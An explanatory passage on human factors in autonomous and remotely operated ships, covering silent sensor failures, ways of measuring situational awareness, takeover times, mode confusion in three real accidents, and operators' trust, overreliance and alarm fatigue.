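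The two results conflict less than they appear to. Kato's conclusion comes from questionnaires completed only by qualified deck officers, who are likely to value time at sea. They rated every listed skill as necessary, so their answers do little to distinguish essential skills from useful ones. The NTNU experiment measured performance, but in situations lasting a minute or less, where quick reactions and skill with a screen may matter more than judgement about weather, traffic and the ship. For a bulk carrier in mid-ocean, Kato's view seems the safer assumption. However, it raises the practical question of where new operators would gain experience at sea, since ships without crews will not provide it.

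### The silent failure

All the difficulties so far assume that somebody calls the operator. The most dangerous case may be the one in which nobody does, because the automation has missed an object and has no record that anything is there. The failure develops in five steps:

1. The sensors pick up no usable signal from, say, a small wooden boat, or the software discards the signal as noise.
2. The software plans a course through what its data show as open water.
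3. No predicted distance falls below the alarm limit, and every self-test passes.
4. The operator's display draws on the same data and also shows open water.
5. The ship holds its course until somebody sees the boat by other means, or the two collide.

The alarm rule in Kato's simulator shows why the third step produces no warning. The system calls for a human when it predicts that another vessel will pass too close within the next 12 minutes. For a vessel ahead, "too close" means within 0.7 nautical miles or 6.4 ship lengths. The system makes this prediction only for vessels that it detects by radar or by AIS, the radio transponders that broadcast a ship's identity and position. It predicts no passing distance for a boat with no transponder and a weak radar echo, so the boat can't trigger the alarm. A classification error can have the same effect. If the software records a drifting boat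 as a buoy outside the channel, it may not call anyone.

IMO's requirement that a system should detect when it leaves its design limits only partly helps. Self-monitoring can catch a failed radar or fog too thick for the cameras, but not a boat missed on a clear day, when the system is still within its limits. SAFEMASS allowed for such failures mainly in Part 2, where it relied on the operator to notice them.

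Only active watching can catch a silent failure, and the operator must have a source of information that does not depend on the automation's list of objects, such as a raw camera picture or a window. How often the operator looks then becomes critical. Suppose that a small container ship is making 15 knots towards a boat that is almost stationary. The figures are again invented. The boat becomes visible on camera at 2 miles, and the ship must start its turn by half a mile, which leaves a window of 6 minutes. If the operator checks the picture at regular intervals, and the boat may appear at any point between two checks, the chance that at least one check falls within the window is:

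*chance = length of the window ÷ interval between checks, up to a maximum of 1*

| Interval between checks | Chance that a check falls within the window |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 100% |
| 10 minutes | 60% |
| 15 minutes | 40% |
| 30 minutes | 20% |

These are upper limits, because the operator also has to recognise the boat when it is on the screen. If the bridge is empty and nobody is watching from ashore, there are no checks, so the chance is zero. A passive operator, who stands by until the system signals, does not protect against this failure either, however fast they would respond to an alarm.

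Active watching is hard to sustain. Johnsen and Park describe a paradox noted by the researcher Peter Hancock, that supervision is monotonous and dulls vigilance, yet a crisis demands a quick and skilled response. Monitoring time had only a small effect in the NTNU experiment, but this is limited reassurance because 30 minutes is a short wait compared with a night watch. The participants also had to detect one event themselves just after the automation had alerted them to another, so they were probably more alert than someone whose ships had needed nothing for a week.

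### How researchers measure awareness

Researchers cannot observe awareness directly, so they infer it in three main ways.

| Measure | How it would work in the night-time crossing | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze-and-ask probes | The simulator stops and the screens go blank. The operator marks where the other vessels are and says which will pass ahead | Knowledge that the operator would normally look up, and anything the questions leave out |
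| Self-ratings | After the trial, the operator scores their own awareness | Whatever the operator never noticed |
| Behaviour | Instruments record where the operator looks, when they act and how close the vessels pass | Whether the operator understood what they saw, or was simply lucky |

The best-known form of freeze-and-ask is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley also developed. The researcher stops the simulation at random moments, asks the operator about the traffic, and compares the answers with the true situation at each level of situational awareness. Müller-Plath, Lehleitner and colleagues, in *How Does Maritime Situation Awareness Depend on Navigation Automation and Mental Workload?*, used SAGAT several times per voyage on a simulated coastal vessel in the Baltic, under low and high workload. Its great advantage is that the operator answers before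 anyone knows how the encounter will end. However, the interruptions are artificial, and the questions may alert operators to things they would otherwise have ignored. The method is also limited to simulators, because researchers can't freeze a real ship.

Self-ratings are easy to collect and don't interrupt the operator, but they fail in the most dangerous cases, because an operator who has missed the wooden boat has no reason to report poor awareness. In the trials with six participants, the researchers also measured objective performance, so they could at least identify anyone who was confident but wrong.

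Kawashima and colleagues combined interviews with eye tracking in a pilot study of three people. They stopped the simulator when the main front view failed, instead of at random, and asked which information the operator had been using and what they planned to do. The eye tracker recorded where the operator had been looking. In the first part of the trial, one person spent 92 per cent of the time on the front view, while another divided their attention almost equally between that view, the chart and the ship's own data. All three looked at the chart more in the second part, after the first failure. The results show that people gather the same picture in different ways, but three subjects are too few to show which habit is safer. The interviews also produced no score for awareness, because their questions had no correct answers.

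Using several measures together helps to locate a problem. If the operator marks every vessel correctly when the simulator freezes but still turns too late, the cause is probably the controls or the time available. If the eye tracker shows that the operator looked straight at the smaller vessel, but the operator leaves it out of the answers, the display is the first thing to check.

### How long a takeover takes

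Estimates of takeover time range from seconds to ten minutes, largely because they measure different things. Wróbel and colleagues mention earlier studies that suggest 20 seconds or somewhat more, but these assume the person is already in the control room. Their own average, about three minutes, includes the time to reach the bridge. *Safety and efficiency of human-MASS interactions* (Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024) cites an analysis by Shyshova and colleagues in which takeovers of automated ships often took longer than expected.

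Johnsen and Park give the highest figure, writing that it can take ten minutes to observe, understand and act correctly in a crisis. The figure comes mainly from EEMUA 191, a guideline for industrial alarm systems, according to which an operator can handle six high-priority alarms in an hour, or one every ten minutes. That is how far apart alarms should be if the operator is to keep up, which is different from how long one response takes. An operator might deal with each alarm in three minutes and need the other seven for the rest of the job.

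Johnsen and Park also cite evidence for shorter times. The pilots of US Airways Flight 1549, which lost all engine power after hitting birds in 2009, took about two minutes to decide what to do before landing on the Hudson River. Johnsen and Park consider this an exceptional minimum, achieved by experienced people with an excellent cockpit. They add that automatic radar plotting aids need one to three minutes to identify a collision problem, and argue that nobody should expect a human to be faster. In their conclusions, they give a range of two to ten minutes.

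The survey of masters provides a rough check on the ten-minute figure. In their most stressful emergencies, the masters had 8.1 minutes on average and reported needing about three. If they had normally needed ten, many of them would have been too late. However, the slowest emergency response in the survey also took ten minutes. Ten minutes is therefore defensible as a cautious allowance for a slow case, but no experiment supports it as a typical time.

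An analyst who needs figures for a ROC should preferably start from measured data. Veitch's *Dataset for* contains the raw results of the 32 trials in the NTNU experiment, including the data needed to calculate reaction times. *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and Utne, 2024) uses data from shore control experiments to study operators' errors. Because the NTNU experiment used windows of 20 and 60 seconds, its reaction times suit a ferry close to other traffic better than an ore carrier in mid-ocean.

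### Whether "loss of SA" explains anything

Some safety researchers object to the idea that an operator "loses" situational awareness (SA). After a collision, investigators know that the other vessel was there and that the operator did not act. They conclude that the operator had lost SA and give this as the cause of the collision. The argument is circular, since the collision is the only evidence for the loss, and it shifts the blame onto the operator. Johnsen and Park cite Miranda, who argued in 2019 that an accident attributed to lost SA indicates a flaw in the system's design. They also draw on van Winsen and Dekker for the view that investigators have a moral duty to defend an operator who inherits a poor system.

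The objection weakens some of the statistics in this field. Johnsen and Park themselves cite a study of accidents involving offshore supply ships, which found that poor SA at the level of perception was a cause in 13 of 23 cases. Because people assigned these causes after they knew how each case had ended, the figure may partly reflect the habits of investigators.

The concept is still useful despite this objection. Freeze-and-ask probes test awareness before the outcome is known, so a low score cannot simply be another name for the accident. The three levels also separate problems that need different remedies. A better camera may help an operator who did not see the boat, but it will not help one who saw it and misjudged its course. Johnsen and Park use the levels to reconstruct what each person perceived, understood and expected, then look for the reasons in the design, the training and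 the time available.

A hazard log should also name the specific failure and its cause for hazards that have not yet caused an accident. For example, "Operator does not see an unlit boat because the fleet screen shows no camera picture" identifies a failure of perception and a cause that the designer can change, and analysts can test in a simulator whether it is true. "Operator loses situational awareness" is too vague to guide a design change.

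## Mode confusion

Mode confusion occurs when an operator believes the system is in a different operating mode from the one it is in, and acts on that belief. An operator who knows where every nearby vessel is and where it is heading can still be wrong about whether they or the automation is steering their own ship. The mode determines which functions the automation performs and which the operator performs, so an operator who is wrong about the mode is also wrong about their own tasks. They may, for instance, push a lever that has no effect.

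Suppose the ship in the night-time crossing fails to turn away from the smaller vessel. An operator who never saw that vessel did not know about the traffic and would have made the same mistake in any mode. An operator who reached for the manual steering button but pressed the one beside it made a slip. The slip becomes mode confusion only if they do not notice it and keep steering as if the ship were in manual mode.

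Distrust is also different from mode confusion, because a distrustful operator knows that the software is steering and switches it off anyway. A 2006 accident on the cruise ship *Crown Princess* is closer to distrust. The second officer knew that the automatic steering was on, and he disengaged it to counter what he perceived as too fast a turn to port. The ship heeled about 24 degrees, injuring 298 people, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Heeling Accident on M/V Crown Princess, Atlantic Ocean Off Port Canaveral, Florida* (2008).

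In Part 1 of SAFEMASS, Øie and colleagues list mode confusion and distrust together as reasons an operator might override automation that is working properly. It is better to record them separately, because a clearer mode display may help a confused operator but will not help a distrustful one, who has read the display correctly.

### How belief and mode come apart

The simplest cause of mode confusion is a mode that changes without a command. Automation that loses a sensor or a data link may switch to a fallback mode. This is often the safest response, but an operator who gave no command has no particular reason to look for a change.

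A control may also do different things in different modes. A joystick that turns the ship in manual steering may do nothing under autopilot, or only shift the autopilot's set course by a few degrees. An operator who is mistaken about the mode moves the joystick correctly for the mode they have in mind, but the ship does not respond as they expect.

Operators can confuse two modes that look alike on a display. "AUTO" on a screen might mean that the software is holding a compass heading, or that it is following a planned route and avoiding other vessels. On an empty sea the ship behaves the same in both cases, so the operator may not find out which mode is active until another vessel appears ahead.

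Confusion can also arise when control passes between two stations. Each may believe the other has control, so nobody steers, or both may believe they have it and give conflicting orders, only one of which takes effect.

### A worked example with four modes

A state diagram shows a system's modes and the events that switch it between them. The one below, written as a table, describes an invented cargo ship with a small maintenance crew on board and an operator in a ROC. In automatic mode, the software steers along the planned route. In remote mode, the ROC operator steers, and in local mode, someone on board does. In the MRC, the ship slows to the lowest speed at which it can hold a heading, and steering orders have no effect.

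| Mode now | Event | Next mode |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | The ROC operator takes control | Remote |
| Automatic | The software reaches a limit and nobody answers within 2 minutes | MRC |
| Remote | The ROC operator hands control back | Automatic |
| Remote | The data link fails for 10 seconds | MRC |
| MRC | The cause has been gone for 30 seconds | Automatic |
| Automatic, remote or MRC | Somebody on board turns the bridge key | Local |
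| Local | Somebody on board turns the key back | Automatic |

Now suppose the operator takes control to pass behind a fishing vessel, and the link drops briefly.

| Time | Event | Actual mode | Mode the operator believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:10:00 | The operator takes control | Remote | Remote |
| 02:11:00 | The link fails and the picture freezes | Remote | Remote |
| 02:11:10 | The link has been down for 10 seconds | MRC | Remote |
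| 02:11:20 | The link returns and the picture moves again | MRC | Remote |
| 02:11:50 | The link has worked for 30 seconds | Automatic | Remote |
| 02:12:00 | The operator orders a turn to starboard | Automatic | Remote |
| 02:12:40 | The ship has not turned | Automatic | Remote, with broken steering |

The last two columns first differ at 02:11:10. The operator gives no steering order for the next 50 seconds, so nothing contradicts the belief until 02:12:00. By then the software has gone back to the planned route, which may lead in front of the fishing vessel. At 02:12:40 the ship is not responding to the operator, and a steering failure would explain this just as well as being in the wrong mode. An operator who decides that the steering has failed will call for an engineer or try a backup system, when taking control again would have worked at once.

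To find such cases before they happen, the analyst can list the system's mode transitions from the design documents and then ask operators to list the ones they know. Four modes allow 12 possible transitions, so the analyst can practically check every one. This ship permits nine. It does not permit a move from the MRC straight to remote mode, so an operator who tries to take control between 02:11:10 and 02:11:50 gets no result either.

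If the operators' list lacks a row, they do not know that the ship can change in that way, and training or a simpler design may help. If they know the row but missed the event, the display is more likely the problem. For example, the operator might know the 10-second rule but think that the picture froze for only five seconds. The operators may also have changed the mode themselves and forgotten. Accidents on three crewed ships provide a case of each.

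### *Royal Majesty*: a known change that nobody noticed

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran aground about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, some 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the GPS antenna had separated enough for the receiver to switch to dead reckoning, according to an NTSB letter on the accident (1997). In this mode, a receiver estimates position from compass heading and speed, without satellites, so it does not correct for drift. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) reports that the receiver signalled the change only with a series of chirps lasting one second in all and the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a display about 3 inches high.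 The receiver had a switch for an external alarm, but nobody had connected one.

The receiver kept sending positions to the autopilot, flagged as invalid. The autopilot could not detect the flag because its manufacturer had not expected a device identifying itself as GPS to send anything except satellite positions. The autopilot also compared the receiver's position with its own dead reckoning and raised an alarm if the two were more than 200 metres apart. But both now relied on dead reckoning, so their positions could agree while the ship drifted. An error of 17 miles over about 33.5 hours is an average drift of half a knot, which takes a ship 200 metres off its track in roughly 13 minutes.

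The officers knew what "SOL" and "DR" meant and had seen them on earlier voyages, but all of them testified that they had not seen either on this one. On earlier voyages, a lost signal had usually set off the autopilot's alarm as well, so the officers may have come to expect a louder warning.

Several signs during the last evening suggested that the ship was off course. The chief officer took a radar echo for the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes because it appeared when and where he expected it. Lookouts reported high red lights that ships in those lanes cannot normally see. The second officer did not see the next buoy but told the master that he had, because the GPS showed the ship on track. The chief officer also testified that he had compared the GPS twice that afternoon with Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system, and found them only about a mile apart, which is hard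 to reconcile with an error that must have been many miles by then.

In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB listed the officers' overreliance on the automation first. It also cited poor training, design deficiencies and the second officer's failure to act on the cues. The mode confusion was the officers' mistaken belief about the receiver's mode, and their overreliance kept them from discovering the mistake.

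### *John S. McCain*: a change the crew did not understand

On 21 August 2017 the US Navy destroyer *John S. McCain* turned into the path of the tanker *Alnic MC* in the Singapore Strait. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured, according to the NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*. The crew believed they had lost steering, but it was available the whole time.

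The Transport Safety Investigation Bureau's *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), the official Singaporean report, gives the sequence of events. At about 04:36 the captain of the John S McCain ordered the steering into "backup manual". The ship had five steering stations, and in this mode a person at any of them could take control without the agreement of whoever was steering. Shortly before 05:20 the captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to steer and adjust the speed at the same time, so he ordered the neighbouring station, the lee helm, to take over the engines. During this change, at about 05:20:40, the steering was also transferred to the lee helm, and nobody noticed.

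The helmsman found that his wheel had no effect and reported a loss of steering. He had been holding some starboard rudder against the current, and without it the ship began to turn to port. Nobody on the bridge checked whether the steering had failed. Sailors at the emergency station in the stern took control twice within 17 seconds and tested the rudder by swinging it 33 degrees to port. The Singaporean investigators thought the repeated transfers had probably added to the confusion over which station was steering.

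A second mode error occurred on the same bridge. The two throttles normally moved together, but transferring engine control to the lee helm had unlinked them. When the lee helmsman reduced speed, he slowed only the port propeller, and the ship turned to port faster. The throttles were on a touch screen, so he could not feel that they were unlinked, as Task & Purpose reported from the NTSB's findings. The ships collided just before 05:24, just over three minutes after steering control moved to another station.

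The NTSB gave the probable cause as a lack of effective oversight by the Navy, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures, and listed backup manual mode as a contributing factor. The evidence supports that order. The ship's written procedures did not describe how to transfer control between stations, according to the findings reprinted by PassageMaker, and several sailors had come from a ship with a different steering system. But the mode's design also mattered. In *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight*, the NTSB noted that backup manual removed a safeguard against inadvertent transfer. With that safeguard in place, the same poorly trained crew might well have kept their steering.

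### *Manawanui*: a change the crew made themselves

HMNZS *Manawanui*, a survey ship of the New Zealand navy, ran onto a reef off Upolu, Samoa, on 5 October 2024 and sank the next day. All 75 people on board abandoned ship safely. The ship steered with two azimuth thrusters, propellers that swivel to push in any direction. Before the grounding, it was surveying close to the reef on a heading of 340 degrees, towards land, and the officer of the watch intended to turn to starboard.

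The times below come from the voyage recorder, as given in the New Zealand Defence Force's *Court of Inquiry*. The last column is partly inferred from what people on the bridge said and did.

| Time | What happened | What the bridge team apparently believed |
|---|---|---|
| 18:13:08 | The autopilot goes on and holds 340 degrees | Unclear |
| 18:14:47 | The officer orders a turn to starboard, but the thrusters do not follow | The ship is under manual control |
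| 18:15:57 | The officer reports "no steering to starboard" | Something is wrong with the steering |
| 18:17:00 | The officer has ordered full power astern, but the thrusters still push ahead | The thruster controls have failed |
| 18:17:59 | The ship hits the reef at about 10.7 knots | The thruster controls have failed |
| 18:27:40 | The crew switch off the autopilot and regain control | The ship had been in autopilot |

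The ship had been moving at about 6 knots when the trouble began, so it sped up while the officer was trying to stop it. Judging from the record, the levers seem to have still controlled the thrusters' power but no longer their direction. If so, each attempt to stop the ship drove it faster towards the reef. A partly working control looks much like a broken one, which may be why nobody thought of the autopilot.

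The inquiry had no simple record of the mode, so it worked out from the thruster movements when the autopilot was on, and made its findings on the balance of probabilities. The conclusion still looks solid, because control came back within seconds of the crew switching the autopilot off, and the recorder picked up somebody saying "it was in auto and I didn't realise".

Having more people on the bridge did not help. A supervisor stood with the officer throughout, the captain arrived 39 seconds before the impact, and others followed, including one the captain called to take over the thruster controls. Even so, nobody switched off the autopilot until nearly ten minutes after the impact. The captain was first told that the engines were at full astern and the ship was not stopping. A briefing like this saves time, but it also passes on any mistake about the mode.

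On both naval ships, the emergency drill for the failure the crew believed they had would have fixed the actual problem, but neither crew took the necessary step in time. On *Manawanui*, the first step for a failed thruster was to take the ship out of autopilot. On *John S. McCain*, pressing an override button on the bridge console would have restored the steering and probably prevented the collision, according to the findings in PassageMaker.

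Both crews had very little time to work out why their ship was not responding. *Manawanui* hit the reef 3 minutes and 12 seconds after the first order that had no effect, and the destroyer's crew had about as long. The time budget for the night-time crossing assumed that the ship would respond once the operator acted. If a mode error is possible, the budget also needs to include time to work out why the ship has not responded.

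Mode confusion is also less open than "loss of situational awareness" to the charge of circular reasoning. The NTSB listed the *John S. McCain* bridge team's loss of awareness as a contributing factor, which adds little to what the collision already showed. It is more informative to say that the steering was at one station while the helmsman thought it had failed at another. Investigators could establish both facts without inferring them from the collision, because the ship's data recorded where control was and the helmsman's report showed what he believed.

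### What 569 decisions before groundings add

Three accidents cannot show how common the problem is, but a larger data set might. In *Human Machine Interaction Failure Modes in Maritime Grounding Accidents*, Kaci and Sharma (2026) assembled one from official reports on 30 groundings since 2012. They identified 569 decision points, moments when someone's action or inaction directly affected the ship's safety margin. They coded each for communication, decision-making, use of information and human factors such as fatigue, then looked for codes that tended to occur together.

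Two patterns accounted for about 63 per cent of the variation. In "Passive Navigation", a lone watchkeeper relies on the automation, does not use the available information and fails to make decisions. In "Overloaded Navigation", a busy team communicates badly and corrects its course too late. *Royal Majesty* looks like the passive pattern, although its officers had lookouts with them. The last minutes on the two naval ships look more like the overloaded pattern.

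The study provides little direct evidence about modes, because none of the listed codes covers an operator who was mistaken about the mode. A case like *Manawanui* would probably be coded as a delayed correction or as poor use of information. The study also has no comparison group of voyages that ended safely, and the 569 points are not independent, since each accident supplied about 19 of them on average. The patterns are useful for describing conditions in which a mode error could go unnoticed, such as a watchkeeper working alone with nobody else to question the mode, or an overloaded team that may not have time to question it.

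### From the bridge to the ROC

All three ships had people on the bridge, but the mechanisms should carry over to a ROC because they come from how the control system works rather than where the operator sits. A ROC may make mode confusion more likely. An operator who watches three ships with four modes each must track 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations. Control can also move between more places, including the ship, the operator's desk and another remote crew. Under the SEAMLESS plan, the transfer to another crew would come at the busiest moment.

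The signs of a wrong mode are probably weaker ashore as well. On *John S. McCain* the helm and the lee helm were both on the bridge, and the helmsman still did not realise that control of the steering had moved to the lee helm. In remote operation the other station may be hundreds of kilometres away. When the ship does not respond, a remote operator can also attribute this to delay in the data link or to the slow turning of a large ship. Neither explanation applied on *Manawanui*, yet the officer took 70 seconds from the first failed order to report that there was no steering.

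The details of the equipment apply less well to autonomous ships. The GPS receiver on *Royal Majesty* was a 1980s design, and a modern system may handle a lost signal quite differently. In a ROC, every order passes through software that could record the mode and show it continuously, which would leave an inquiry like the one into *Manawanui* with less to reconstruct. Still, the fault on *Royal Majesty* arose largely because the makers of two products had different ideas of what a GPS signal meant. An autonomous ship also combines equipment from several suppliers, so the same kind of mismatch could occur between, for example, the navigation software and the operator's display.

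An analyst can take scenarios for the hazard workshop from these accidents, but cannot use them to estimate how often mode errors occur. The accidents are known because the mode error ended in a loss, and nobody counts the times an officer notices within seconds that the autopilot is still on.

Simulator trials could provide some of the missing evidence with little extra work. When researchers freeze a trial to question the operator, they could also ask which mode each of the operator's ships is in and what would make it change. In the worked example, an operator stopped at 02:11:30 might locate the fishing vessel perfectly but wrongly give their own ship's mode as "remote".

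## Too much and too little trust in automation

An operator who knows where the traffic is and which mode the ship is in must still judge how well the software will handle the situation. In the night-time crossing, an operator who trusts the software too much may finish a job in the engine room before going to the bridge, while one who trusts it too little may interrupt a turn that would have cleared the other vessel.

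### Trust and reliance

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Recent studies of autonomous ships still draw on their review.

Reliance is behaviour, such as staying in the cabin while the software steers. Trust influences reliance, but so do workload, situational awareness and self-confidence. An operator may trust the automation but have no time to switch it on. An inexperienced operator may leave it in control because they trust their own ship handling even less. Part 1 of SAFEMASS (Øie et al.) lists this as a hazard.

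When an operator ignores an alarm, it matters whether the cause is too much trust or too little. An operator might stay in the cabin out of too much trust in the navigation software, because it has always handled such encounters. An operator might also stay because the last ten alarms were false and have destroyed any trust in the alarm.

### Calibration

Trust calibration is the match between how far an operator trusts the automation and how reliable it is in the situation at hand. Lee and See draw it as a graph, with trust on one axis and the automation's capability on the other. This is a simplified version:

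| | Low reliability | Medium reliability | High reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High trust** | Far too much trust | Too much trust | Calibrated |
| **Medium trust** | Too much trust | Calibrated | Too little trust |
| **Low trust** | Calibrated | Too little trust | Far too little trust |

Too much trust in automation tends to lead to overreliance, where operators fail to step in when needed, and too little tends to lead to needless overrides. Low trust is appropriate when the system is unreliable.

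A ship's place on this chart depends on what it encounters. In an invented example, the software mishandles 1 in 1,000 encounters with merchant ships in open water but 1 in 10 encounters with small fishing boats. If fishing boats make up 5 per cent of all encounters, the overall failure rate is about 6 in 1,000. An operator whose trust matches that average is slightly too wary in open water and too trusting among fishing boats, where the software fails about 17 times as often as the operator expects.

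Lee and See use the term "specificity" for the ability to distinguish such cases. An operator with high specificity trusts the track-keeping more than the collision avoidance, and trusts both less when fog comes in. They also distinguish between trust based on what the automation has done so far, on how it works, and on what its designers built it to do. Trust based only on past performance is the most fragile, and it is also the easiest kind to acquire on a long, quiet passage.

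### How overreliance develops

On a ship like the SAFEMASS bulk carrier, an operator might go to the bridge for every alarm during the first week and find each time that the ship is already turning. By the third week, the operator might read the message on the portable alarm and wait to see whether it clears, which it usually does. This can lead to the hazard that Øie and colleagues describe, in which the operator deliberately stays away from the bridge because they have so often seen the automation succeed in similar situations. The operator may also stay away because another task seems more important, which is a problem of workload rather than trust.

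A run of successes is weaker evidence of reliability than it feels. Software that fails once in 200 encounters on average has a 22 per cent chance of completing 300 encounters without failure. Even software that fails once in 100 has about a 5 per cent chance. And 300 successes in open water are little evidence of how the software will perform in a busy strait.

As trust grows, the operator checks less often. In the earlier example of the unlit boat, looking at the camera every 15 minutes instead of every 5 reduced the chance of a check in time from 100 to 40 per cent. While the sea is empty, the operator sees no sign of this added risk. *What factors may influence decision-making* (2022), a systematic review of research on operating uncrewed vehicles, adds that people may not know an automated system's limits, and so may not know when to take back control. Poornikoo (2024), in a doctoral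 thesis on remote ship operation, expects distance from the ship to make complacency worse.

Overreliance can do harm even if an operator only delays responding to a call. In the time budget for the night-time crossing, the nearer operator had a margin of one minute, so taking two minutes to finish a job first would exceed it.

Two simulator experiments from 2020 are relevant here, although both used conventional bridges and are now mainly of historical interest. In *An Analytical Assessment of the Situational Awareness of Seafarers*, Chan, Pazouki and Norman had 36 cadets and 14 qualified officers each stand three 20-minute watches on a simulated bulk carrier. In one watch, the rudder moved 7.5 degrees to starboard. In another, the gyrocompass, which supplies the ship's heading to the autopilot and the displays, drifted by 3 degrees a minute and took the ship off course. An alarm sounded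 once the ship was about 20 degrees off. The third watch had only fire alarm tests.

| Response | Rudder fault | Gyrocompass drift |
|---|---|---|
| Reacted before the alarm | 26 people | 8 people |
| Reacted only after the alarm | 19 people | 7 people |
| Never reacted | 5 people | 35 people |

Chan and colleagues suggest that complacency may explain the poor result for the gyrocompass. But they did not measure trust, and this fault was much harder to see. The heading display and the radar still showed the ship on course, so the signs were a clicking magnetic compass, the clouds and the movement of other vessels. Inexperience only partly explains the result, because half of the qualified officers also missed the drift.

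Of those who had not yet noticed the fault, 19 of 24 reacted after the rudder alarm sounded, but only 7 of 42 reacted after the gyrocompass alarm. They had about a minute less to react to the gyrocompass alarm, but that hardly explains so large a gap. Perhaps they thought the gyrocompass alarm was false because it contradicted every main display.

The other experiment, *Are You Planning to Follow Your Route?* (Aylward, Weber and colleagues, 2020), tested a navigation aid that shows the next seven waypoints of another ship's route on the electronic chart and predicts where the two ships will meet. The prediction holds only if both ships keep to the routes they have broadcast. Twenty-four experienced navigators took part at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden and at a maritime school in Southampton. In each of six traffic scenarios, twelve had the aid and twelve did not.

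| Result | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches of the COLREGs | 2 | 11 |
| Average distance when taking action | 3.6 nautical miles | 4.1 nautical miles |
| Average closest distance after the action | 0.9 nautical miles | 1.1 nautical miles |

With the aid, navigators acted earlier and passed farther apart, but broke the COLREGs more often. They may have used the extra information to arrange a wider passage, which is sensible between two ships but can surprise a third that expects everyone to follow the rules. Aylward and colleagues counted a manoeuvre as a breach even if the ships had agreed on it by radio, and they had too little data for statistical conclusions. The result justifies testing such aids before relying on them, but does not prove that they are unsafe.

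The navigators' answers suggest that overreliance is a real possibility. Seventeen of the 24 considered the route information trustworthy most of the time or always. Fourteen saw a high or extremely high risk that navigators would rely on it too much.

### How distrust develops

Some operators will start out doubting the automation. Norwegian SciTech News' *Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* (2026) describes a study in which Asbjørn Lein Aalberg and Trond Kongsvik of NTNU analysed free-text answers from 1,009 captains and mates on Norwegian ships. They sorted the answers into 12 themes, including unreliable sensors, emergencies and the need for manual override. Aalberg was surprised by how many respondents worried most about their own skills and about becoming too dependent on the technology. One wrote that crews were getting lazy because they expected an alarm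 for everything. The same people may therefore distrust the automation and still expect to rely on it too much.

Experience on watch then changes this starting point. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), an experiment from outside shipping, found that a failure shifts trust more than a success. It also found that people judge a decision by how it turned out, which is called outcome bias. A badly timed turn may therefore raise trust if it happens to end well.

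Poornikoo, Gyldensten and Vesin (2024) had 30 people supervise simulated autonomous ships and introduced a malfunction. Afterwards the participants trusted the automation less, judged it less reliable and monitored it differently. In the study's computer model of trust, an early fault damaged trust more than an equally serious later one. So far this effect of timing comes only from the model, not from the participants, but if it holds at sea, a ship's first weeks in service could affect its operators' trust for a long time.

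An operator can also lose trust when nothing has failed. In *Experimental trust dynamics modelling in supervised autonomous ship navigation* (Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025), 26 seafarers watched a simulated bulk carrier avoid a container ship approaching from starboard. They believed software was in control, but an experienced ship handler was steering according to a script. The bulk carrier avoided a collision every time, whether it turned right at the usual time, as the COLREGs require, turned left against the rules, or turned right very early or at the last moment.

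Operators' trust rose slowly during routine sailing, dropped when the ship chose and carried out its manoeuvre, and partly recovered afterwards. Breaking the rules, turning at the last moment and turning very early all lowered trust, even though an early turn leaves more room. Making the software more cautious could therefore make operators trust it less.

These effects were modest. Averaged over all the manoeuvres, trust at the five stages of the encounter ranged only from 3.62 to 3.94 on a seven-point scale. In the statistical model, the manoeuvre, the stage and the participants' backgrounds together explained 34 per cent of the variation in trust, and other differences between individuals explained a further 43 per cent. Two operators who watch the same turn may therefore trust the automation to quite different degrees.

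The participants could not take control, so the experiment does not show whether any of them would have overridden the ship. An operator who can take control might override a correct turn. Suppose the software turns to starboard at 6 miles for a fishing vessel that the operator has not seen. After two false alarms that night, the operator sees only dark water ahead and decides that the software is wrong again. They switch to manual and steer back to the planned route, which leads towards the fishing vessel. If the fishing vessel then moves away by itself, the operator never learns that the turn was right and continues to distrust the software.

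### When most alarms are false

Even a good alarm can be wrong most of the time if real danger is rare. Suppose that 1 encounter in 200 is dangerous, that the system raises an alarm in 95 per cent of dangerous encounters, and that it also raises one in 5 per cent of safe encounters. These figures are invented. In 20,000 encounters:

- 100 are dangerous, and 95 of them raise an alarm;
- 19,900 are safe, and 995 of them raise an alarm.

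The operator hears 1,090 alarms, of which 95 are real:

*share of alarms that are real = 95 ÷ (95 + 995) ≈ 9%*

There are therefore about ten false alarms for every real one. The next table shows what happens when one of the assumptions changes.

| Assumption changed | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 995 | 9% |
| The system detects 99% of dangers | 99 | 995 | 9% |
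| Only 1% of safe encounters raise an alarm | 95 | 199 | 32% |
| 1 encounter in 20 is dangerous | 950 | 950 | 50% |

Better detection hardly changes the operator's experience, because nearly all the alarms come from the many safe encounters. Reducing false alarms helps much more. In the last row, the equipment is the same but the waters are more dangerous, and half the alarms are real. An operator who learned to doubt the alarm in mid-ocean would make a serious mistake by doubting it as much in a strait.

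Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond more slowly, or not at all, after many alarms that needed no action. If the bridge is four minutes away, an operator who answers ten false alarms spends 80 minutes walking there and back, and staying put would have been the right choice all ten times. If the operator eventually answers only half of the alarms, the chance that a dangerous encounter produces both an alarm and a response falls from 95 per cent to about 48 per cent. With the better sensor in the second row of the table, that chance would still be only about 50 per cent.

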